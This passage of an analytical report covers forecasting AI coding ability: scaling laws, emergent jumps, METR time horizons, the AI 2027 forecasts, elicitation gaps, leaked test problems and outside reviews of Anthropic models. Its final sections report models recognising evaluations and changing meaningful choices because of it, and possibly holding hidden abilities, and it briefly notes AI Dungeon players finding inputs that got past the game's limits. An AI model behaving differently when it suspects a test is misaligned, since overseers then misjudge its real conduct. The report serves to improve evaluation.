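If r is 1 and the first success comes on attempt 8,000, the estimate is 0.0125%. One success gives a rough estimate for one problem, but the errors partly cancel over a whole test. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts, which let them detect pass rates of around 0.001%.

Researchers trained a series of small models and used those with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the HumanEval score of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They predicted 5.987%, and the actual score was 5.990%. Such a close match must be partly luck. For a second series, trained on different data, the same method predicted 4.40% when the actual score was 4.28%, and on a test of guessing film titles from emoji its forecast was 19% too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used to make the forecast.

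Even so, the method helps with a weakness of the GPT-4 forecast, which had to leave out problems that the smaller models never solved. Giving those models more attempts leaves fewer unsolved problems. For the rest, Hu and colleagues estimated the pass rate from the model's loss on a reference solution, so each of those problems still needed one.

### Jumps that remain under finer measures

Hu and colleagues also studied eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five, the pass rate accelerated as the models grew, rising faster than the usual scaling law allows. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded within the limit on attempts, so there was too little data to tell whether the pass rate accelerated.

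The step-by-step arithmetic can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the usual law, the whole task improves more slowly than that law predicts, because the hardest step limits it more and more. They suggested instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a better one taking over at larger sizes. This fits their curves, but they did not look inside the models to check it. If it is right, a forecast based on small models will be too low because it reflects only the weaker mechanism.

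*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that on simple tasks, such as copying a string, models gained the ability abruptly during training, when they learned which earlier parts of the text to attend to. Putting that attention pattern into an earlier saved version of the model gave that version the ability too. The timing varied randomly between training runs, but larger models gained the ability earlier and more often.

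A developer who trains one model of each size therefore can't easily tell whether a jump came from the extra size or from a lucky run. It is unclear how far this applies to coding, because writing a program draws on many small skills, and their separate jumps may average out into a smooth rise. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

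### Bug fixing, translation and commit messages

Most of this evidence comes from arithmetic, puzzles and short functions. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) looked for jumps in performance on more practical tasks, using a procedure called EmergentEval. The researchers tested four sizes of the CodeGen model, from 350 million to 16.1 billion parameters, on 100 examples each of fixing bugs in Java, translating Java into C#, and writing commit messages, the short notes that describe a change to a program.

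For each task, the researchers drew the best straight line through the four scores. They called an ability emergent if the scores typically missed the line by more than 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. They found no sudden improvement on any of the three tasks. One bug-fixing prompt crossed the threshold, but only because the largest model's score dropped. That model had begun its answers with a comment, and the test scored only the first line.

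O'Brien and colleagues found weak evidence against emergence in coding. They didn't run the programs, and the models almost never matched the reference exactly, so the results depend on textual similarity scores, which are a poor guide to whether code works.

The threshold for emergence was also very high. Under the two formulas O'Brien and colleagues used, a model family that scored zero at the three smaller sizes and 65% at the largest would still count as showing no emergence. They also acknowledge that Wei and colleagues had seen emergence only in models with tens of billions of parameters or more.

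### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to predict

To predict a score on a multiple-choice test, a forecaster has to predict the probability the model gives each wrong answer as well as the right one, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% on a question with four choices. It is marked right if it splits the remaining 60% evenly, because each wrong answer gets only 20%, but it is marked wrong if it puts all 60% on one wrong answer.

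*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* measured how much predictability is lost when a model's raw probabilities are converted into benchmark scores, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability closely followed compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. When the probability was measured relative to the listed choices, this held for only 40%. Averaging over many questions didn't solve the problem, and neither did using the Brier score, a smoother measure that had made some jumps disappear in a 2023 study.

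Scoring code with unit tests mostly avoids this problem, because a correct program doesn't have to compete with a list of wrong answers. Schaeffer and colleagues noted in their study of the Pythia models that pass@k is a continuous probability. If a model has a 40% chance of writing a working program, about 40% of its attempts pass, no matter how the rest are divided among faulty programs.

Wrong programs can still affect the score in two ways. If a scaffold generates many programs and submits the most common one, a popular wrong program can beat the right one, as a wrong option can in a multiple-choice test. Some wrong programs also pass because the tests are weak. When Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems, the number with a passing solution fell from 33 to 29. One program that was supposed to recognise a certain type of number only checked whether the input was 383,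 the only positive example in its tests. The share of wrong programs that pass does not necessarily grow in the same way as the share of correct ones.

### What a developer can do with a finer measure

A release decision depends little on whether a jump in ability comes from a sudden change inside the model or from steady improvement at individual steps, because users benefit from finished programs and an attacker gains little from a break-in that fails at the last step. If success on 20-step tasks rises from 36% to 82%, the developer needs safeguards for a model that usually succeeds.

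How testers score a task affects how much warning the developer gets. Suppose a dangerous task has 100 steps, and three successive models have the reliabilities in the table above. A tester who makes 20 attempts with each of the first two models will probably see no successes, and will then be surprised by the third model's 37% success rate. If the tester also scores the separate steps, they will see the error rate halve between the first model and the second, and can work out that another large drop would make the whole task feasible.

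Repeated sampling can give a similar warning without breaking the task into steps, but it is only practical when attempts take little time and compute and can be checked automatically, as with short functions. For an agent that works for hours, even a 0.6% success rate means about 170 full attempts for each expected success. Scoring the steps of such a long task takes less compute, but the tester has to know what the steps are, and a model may find a different route.

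Neither method covers abilities that nobody thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy game that ran on a tuned version of GPT-3. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic. Because some abilities improve at an accelerating rate, a developer should treat a low but rising success rate on a dangerous task as a reason to test more and prepare safeguards, even if the danger is several models away on the fitted curve.

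## Can the trend across past models predict the next one?

Past models give a rough idea of how well the next ones will code, but a forecast made a year ahead can miss by more than 20 percentage points. The methods in the last two sections require access to the models, or at least knowledge of their training compute, which most leading developers keep secret. Release dates and test scores are public, so an outsider can plot them, draw a line through the best models and extend it. This method assumes that progress will continue at its past pace, but the pace has changed since 2024.

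### From a release date to a test score

The frontier is the best result that any model has reached by a given date, and Pimpale and colleagues tried six ways of forecasting it. The method they applied to coding agents has two steps. It predicts a model's general ability from its release date with a straight line, then predicts the benchmark score from that ability with an S-curve:

$$z=c\,t+d,\qquad y=\sigma(e\,z+f)$$

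Here t is the release date, z is the ability rating, y is the score, σ is the standard S-curve from 0 to 1, and the other letters are constants from the fit.

The rating comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to models that were the best of their time. The release date stands in for the larger training runs and better methods that have improved models over time.

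On an S-curve, steady progress in ability produces uneven progress in scores. Suppose a score takes a year to rise from 20% to 50%. If ability keeps improving at the same rate, the score reaches 80% a year later and 94% the year after that.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods on 38 models with known scores on six benchmarks, sorting the models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models (the root-mean-square error, which weights large misses more heavily). An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

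| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through the Arena rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through a summary of other benchmark scores | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The summary in the last row is a single number that captures most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. It gave the best results, but Pimpale and colleagues used the Arena rating for their real forecasts because nearly every leading model had one.

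Adding a middle step made the forecasts from release dates more accurate, whereas Krajewski and colleagues had found that predicting the loss first made scaling laws less accurate. The backtest was easy, though, because some of its test periods lasted only two months and none of the six benchmarks involved coding agents. Its error of 0.095 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate an agent forecast for the following year would be.

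### How the forecasts for January 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts in February 2025. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, they made one forecast for their own simple scaffold (little elicitation) and one for the best public setups (much elicitation). For RE-Bench, they had scores for only eight models, all with little elicitation.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best known score of a model out by then | Median forecast date for 90%, or 1.0 on RE-Bench (95% interval) | When a model had reached it |
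|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% with little elicitation, 87% with much | 80.9% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | By June 2026 |
| Cybench | 55% with little elicitation, 66% with much | 89% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | By February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.04 | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | By November 2025 |

The forecast dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume a lot of elicitation. In November 2025, Anthropic reported the 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, the same model that scored 89% on Cybench. The 1.04 on RE-Bench is for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also from November 2025. The developers used their own setups, so these scores fairly test the forecasts that assume a lot of elicitation, but not the forecasts of 54% and 55%.

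The SWE-bench Verified forecast was close. It was six points too high, and the predicted date for 90% was at most about three months early. Part of the error may come from the flawed problems that OpenAI's audit found. A model that solved all the other problems would score about 84%, so a model that hadn't seen the answers probably couldn't have scored 87%.

The Cybench forecast was 23 points too low. Claude Opus 4.6, which was public by February 2026, scores 100%, so a model passed 90% two months before the start of the forecast's 95% interval for that milestone. Pimpale and colleagues had noted that few people had yet put much effort into eliciting Cybench performance, so their high-elicitation forecast reflected setups that were easy to improve.

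A Google model reached the expert baseline of 1.0 on RE-Bench about a year before the forecast's median date. That was within the 95% interval, but only because the interval spans nearly eight years, which is too wide to plan around. Google may also have gotten better performance out of its model than METR had from the eight models in the data.

All three forecast ranges extended further towards late dates than early ones, yet models reached the marks on Cybench and RE-Bench at least ten months before the median dates. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than forecast. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through pretraining, and some of the team thought the forecasts too conservative because they left out recent gains from letting a model use more computing power on each answer. The two forecasts that underestimated progress concern hacking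 and AI research, where a late forecast leaves a developer less time to prepare safeguards.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, which makes it a poor scale for long-range forecasts. METR instead measures how long the tasks that a model can complete would take a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

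METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the models, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR uses estimates when it lacks reliable times. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

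The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 80% horizon is about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. With that ratio, the formula gives a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 36% of ten-hour tasks.

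These averages don't show how much results vary between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who are slower than its regular staff would be.

### Doubling every seven months, or every four?

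The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The doubling time for the whole period remained about 196 days, but it was 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Some of this speed-up came from the change of tasks. The old tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days for the period since 2023. Switching to the new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, although neither model had changed.

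METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026, covering newer models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The choice of doubling time matters a lot, even over a single year:

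$$2^{12/7}\approx 3.3,\qquad 2^{12/4}=8$$

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. After one year, the horizon would be about 17 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 43 hours if it doubled every four. After two years, the forecasts would be 57 hours and 341 hours, or about a week and a half of work and two months of work.

If a working week is about 40 hours, the four-month rate was much closer to what happened in 2026. But the measurements are too imprecise to establish which rate is more accurate. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and from the top of that range even the seven-month rate reaches 40 hours in a year. The starting and ending measurements also come from different sets of tasks.

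Informed people have both overestimated and underestimated progress. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. The following January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is near the top of Cotra's January range.

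The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. At one doubling every four months, that is nearly five months of progress. A developer who ties a safeguard to a horizon of, say, 40 hours could therefore introduce it nearly five months early or late, even with the right growth rate.

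It's also unclear whether each doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with little improvement in the model, while growing from 30 minutes to five hours takes much more. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from models moving through the range where little improvement was needed.

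That can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes on the newer set of tasks, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are above the easy stretch, and the increase amounts to one doubling every 3.7 months, although two models are weak evidence of a trend.

### The superhuman coder forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, based its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* partly on METR's trend. In the scenario, the leading company has a "superhuman coder" in 2027. With 5% of its computing power, the company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

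The scenario's date was earlier than most of the forecasts behind it. Two of the forecasters gave medians of 2028 and 2030 after allowing for outside factors, with ranges running to 2040 and beyond 2050. The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the same forecast, gave 2033 and expected a wait about three times as long as the others did.

A lot depended on whether each doubling of the horizon would be quicker than the one before. The two forecasters gave this a probability of 40% and 45%, and modelled it by making each doubling take 10% less time. If the first takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 29 months instead of 45. The doubling times then add up to a finite total:

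$$4.5\times(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots)=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}$$

After 45 months the horizon would be infinite. METR (2026) says there is a good argument that growth must eventually speed up, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no upper limit on task length, but there is little data on how sharply. In the group's later model, the assumption about this speed-up can move the forecast from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). That research note uses eight adjustable quantities instead of 33, partly to avoid such sensitivity.

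*AI 2027* predicted its early milestones too soon. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader pointed out that the scenario had SWE-bench scores reaching 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. Another noted that the accelerating version of the forecast had the 80% horizon reaching four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 did better in November, but its 80% horizon was only about an hour if the usual fivefold ratio between 50% and 80% horizons held.

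The forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions. They now forecast an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. This milestone differs from the one they used in 2025, so the dates aren't directly comparable. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

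Nobody can score the superhuman coder forecast yet, because 2027 hasn't begun. The scenario overestimated progress on coding tests in 2025, but it may turn out to have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (November 2026) that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. The forecast's median date can shift by 18 months in one quarter, so those making a release decision would do best to prepare for several dates.

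### When new models leave the trend

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which forecasters can still use after models have nearly solved any one test. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating GPT-6 Astra's previous record by five points, or about four months of progress at the usual pace. Epoch AI judged that the model had beaten the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month, so the jump was not limited to one company.

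METR estimated that Anthropic's models' scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Someone who had extended the earlier trend from that point would have predicted only about half of the gain that followed. METR also estimated that the underlying pace of progress had about doubled, and Mowshowitz gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for that increase.

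These departures from the trend matter more than their number suggests, because a lasting change of pace makes the forecast worse every month, whereas random misses would fall on both sides of the line and partly cancel out. Forecasters also can't recognise such a change quickly, because only a few frontier models appear each year. One strong model may be luck, and by the time forecasters have seen the three or four needed to confirm the new pace, the developer may already have released them.

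A forecaster needs to know what caused the faster pace to judge whether it will last. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. If that is right, progress could keep speeding up as the models improve. If the cause was instead a training method that gives a one-time boost, the old pace could return. Outsiders can't check which explanation is right because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

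### Tests that run out, and work they leave out

Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model fails. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left few failures to show where its limit was. The resulting interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

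Longer tasks help, but it is hard to measure how long they take people. The January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The horizons of the strongest models, which matter most for release, therefore depend on some of the least reliable data.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam's figures imply that the 80% horizon on real work is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The same models' estimated horizons on METR's scale were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

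Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Naam inferred the longer horizons from scores on the Epoch index, not from METR measurements, and some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone. Four months is also a short time to judge a growth rate. But a gap of more than thirtyfold is too large to ignore, and other evidence points the same way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own staff's tasks, none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

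A forecaster who reads a 40-hour horizon as a week of an employee's work will therefore expect too much too soon. The gap between METR's tests and ordinary office work is less reassuring about misuse, because dangerous tasks may resemble the tests more closely than office work does. The trends have been steepest where a computer can check the result, and an attacker can often check whether a break-in worked.

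## Why can a model do more than its tests showed?

A test shows what a model did with the tools, time and number of attempts its testers gave it. Users who give it more can get it to do more, so even after training, a developer doesn't know the model's full ability. But some test scores are too high, because the model has seen the answers or the grader accepts bad code.

### What better elicitation adds

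In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold built by Pimpale and colleagues, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold. They forecast that the best model of January 2026 would reach 54% with the simple scaffold, which is less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached with the better one.

The two scaffolds differed in several ways, so the two scores don't show how much of the gain came from extra computation and how much from instructions written for that benchmark. Those instructions would be little help elsewhere, so a company using the model on its own code might have gained less than 29 points.

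The gain from extra attempts is easier to isolate. In the puzzle experiment of Cheng and colleagues, the trained model was about five times as likely to succeed at least once in 1,024 tries as in a single try. Few testers can afford 1,024 attempts at a task that keeps an agent busy for hours. Suppose they make 20 and all of them fail. The true success rate p could still be as high as the value at which 20 straight failures would happen one time in twenty:

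$$(1-p)^{20}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 0.14$$

An attacker with that success rate who made 30 independent attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Twenty failures therefore rule out a reliable ability, but not one that a patient attacker could use. They also rule out a reliable ability only for the scaffold the testers used.

A model may also do more when it is given a longer run. *How good is Mythos?* describes a practice network where a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. Claude Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to finish it, but the best of Claude Opus 4.6's ten attempts had already completed 28 steps. Results varied considerably with the evaluation budget. Most older models had been given fewer attempts or fewer tokens, so the analysis could not fit a trend to this measure. Some of the apparent progress between two models may come from a larger test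 budget.

A model may also stop before it has used its budget. On CoBench, Anthropic's internal test of diagnosing engineering problems, Claude Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff had the impression that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One explanation Anthropic offered is that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations on the same token budget, though the company didn't think this had changed the score much.

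Users can also train a model further if they have its weights or if the developer offers tuning as a service. In 2021, extra tuning raised Codex's one-attempt score on HumanEval by about nine points. Zhang and colleagues estimated a much larger rise, from 3% to 94%, for models of one size on competition mathematics. Better pretraining may explain part of that rise, so a user who tunes an old model shouldn't expect to gain as much. But testing an open-weight model on its release day can't account for training methods invented later.

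Testers sometimes use a version of a model specially tuned not to refuse, so they can see the worst it could do, but this version can be weaker than the normal one. Anthropic gave specialists such a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 for its biology tests. The company suspected that some of the model's weaknesses were more pronounced in this version than in the normal one, and said that this modestly reduced its confidence in the results.

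### When the tasks run out

To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that it fails. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, and METR could not set an upper bound because it did not have enough hard tasks ready to run.

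METR saw Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks and, in a more open-ended research task, make poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on these observations, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. This is an informed opinion about work much longer than most of METR's tasks, and METR wanted more time, more tests and more information from the developer before it would be more confident.

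METR had already acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that even its enlarged task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's progress report of February 2026. When METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

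Adding easy tasks doesn't help. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 passed 98% of the 82 tasks that take a person up to four minutes, which gives almost no information about its limits. On METR's usual curve, if a model's horizon doubled from 12 hours to 24, its expected failures on 82 four-minute tasks would fall from about one to about half of one, which nobody would notice. The essay calls for tasks of 16 hours to five days, which are expensive because someone has to build each one and skilled people then have to work on it for days to provide a comparison. It also objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or OpenAI's current Codex, two popular coding agents. If models perform better in those than in METR's scaffold, METR's results are too low even on tasks of the right length.

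METR's November update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but Kinniment and colleagues still put "getting harder to measure" in its title. Models can still fail at open-ended work. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people on one of the new tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. But testers can't check such work by running a program, so they need human judges, who take longer and may disagree.

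### Leaning on the developer's evidence

METR relied mostly on its own tests to assess Mythos 5. For Mythos 5.1, according to its September 2026 summary, it relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic supplied, along with background trends. It used three tests of its own as a supplement. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The other two involved open-ended research and judging arguments. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on the speedrun but stayed below expert level on the other two.

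METR also became more confident about the upper limit of Mythos 5.1's abilities by using a source it could not disclose, so readers cannot see part of the evidence. The tests on Mythos 5 had failed to establish such a limit.

METR (2026) believed that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on the speedrun and on what Anthropic had told it in another questionnaire and interview. But one contest is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and when METR tested Mythos 5.1, it had already said that Anthropic's training might have been optimised for tasks like the speedrun. METR didn't move towards relying on the developer's evidence in every case, since its September 2026 summary on Claude Opus 5.5 describes testing on five tasks.

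METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the summary appeared. In a later report, METR calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept training it. Any ability the model gained in those weeks would be missing from METR's observations.

Anthropic did not pay METR for these evaluations, which removes one conflict of interest. METR wrote the first draft of each summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The greater weakness is that a developer who supplies most of the evidence also decides what to supply, and ten business days is not enough time to repeat 212 benchmarks. Agreement between METR and Anthropic is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from two separate sets of tests. METR also said it had not tried to verify whether the models complied with any particular threshold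 in Anthropic's policies, so its summaries don't amount to approval of a release.

More information from the developer doesn't have to make a reviewer more lenient. METR later got far deeper access to Anthropic's internal data to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Using that data, METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a view it might never have reached from a few weeks of outside testing.

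Readers can't retrace the argument because Anthropic redacted parts of the wider study. The company said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping its competitors. The agreement allowed METR to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

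Other reviews have had weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has announced a new policy on independent evaluators. For now, the public is least able to check the reasoning of the outsiders who know most about a model.

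### Scores that are too high

Leaked test problems inflate a score in a way that is easy to calculate, if the tester knows how many leaked. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the problems and solves a share q of the others. Its score s is then

$$s=m+(1-m)q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

If a model scored 80% on a test and had memorised a fifth of the problems, it would have solved 75% of the unfamiliar ones. If it had memorised half, it would have solved only 60% of them. Testers rarely know what share of the problems a model has memorised. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of such leaks, but a model that can reproduce part of an official fix might still have solved the problem without having seen that fix.

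Practice on similar tasks has a milder version of the same effect, which is why METR's suspicion about the speedrun matters. A model that has practised many speed contests really is good at them, but it may not have improved as much at research that isn't timed or automatically scored.

Faulty graders can make a score too low or too high. The same audit found tests that rejected working code. But OpenAI had picked its 138 problems because one of its models often failed them, and problems picked that way are likely to have overly strict tests. Overly lenient tests would mostly be among the other 362 problems, where wrong programs can pass unnoticed. In the study by Austin and colleagues, some wrong programs passed until the researchers wrote harder tests.

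Developers can also make mistakes when they write up their results. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its safety report on Mythos 5. The report had described a change to how the BenchCAD benchmark was graded, but the published scores came from runs made before that change took effect. Anyone who relied on the description to compare those scores with another model's would have been comparing different tests.

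Even a fair set of unit tests checks only part of what a programmer does. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. In a later METR study, project maintainers would have rejected many changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. In the invented example, if the model solves 75% of unfamiliar problems and maintainers would reject a third of those solutions, it does acceptable work on 50% of the problems, well below its published 80%.

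These corrections and the gains from better elicitation matter to different people, so they don't simply cancel out. Untidy code matters to a maintainer who has to work with it for years, but not to someone breaking into a system who only needs the program to work once. The same score can therefore overstate a model's value to a software company and understate its danger.

### Models that recognise a test

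Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines what Anthropic reported about this for Mythos 5.2. In an automated audit of the model's behaviour, the company's reviewing system flagged 43% of transcripts as cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a meaningful choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

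cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, either in direction or in size. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results a little or a lot. The figure also comes from an audit of conduct, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 held anything back on coding tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the developer will misjudge how it acts in ordinary use. A coding score would be too low only if the model also tried less hard.

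Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. But it lists among its limitations that the company might be underestimating both these abilities and how often models recognise tests. More attempts and better scaffolds may not reveal hidden abilities, because a model that recognises one attempt as a test may recognise the others too.

### What a tester can still report

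A successful run proves that the model can do the task in at least one setup, if the answer hadn't leaked and the grader was right. Testers can therefore report a lower bound on the model's ability with some confidence. METR's results for Mythos 5 are useful as a lower bound because the model solved tasks that earlier public models had not, whatever its upper limit is.

The bound is much more useful when reported with the effort behind it, meaning the scaffold and tools, the number of attempts, the tokens or hours allowed for each, and any extra tuning. Readers can then judge whether a customer or an attacker could easily put in more effort. A 40% score from one short attempt leaves far more room for improvement than the same score after a month's work by specialists.

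Testers can also show how the score grew as they spent more. In this invented example, both models would look the same to a tester who stopped at one million tokens:

| Tokens allowed per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 40% |
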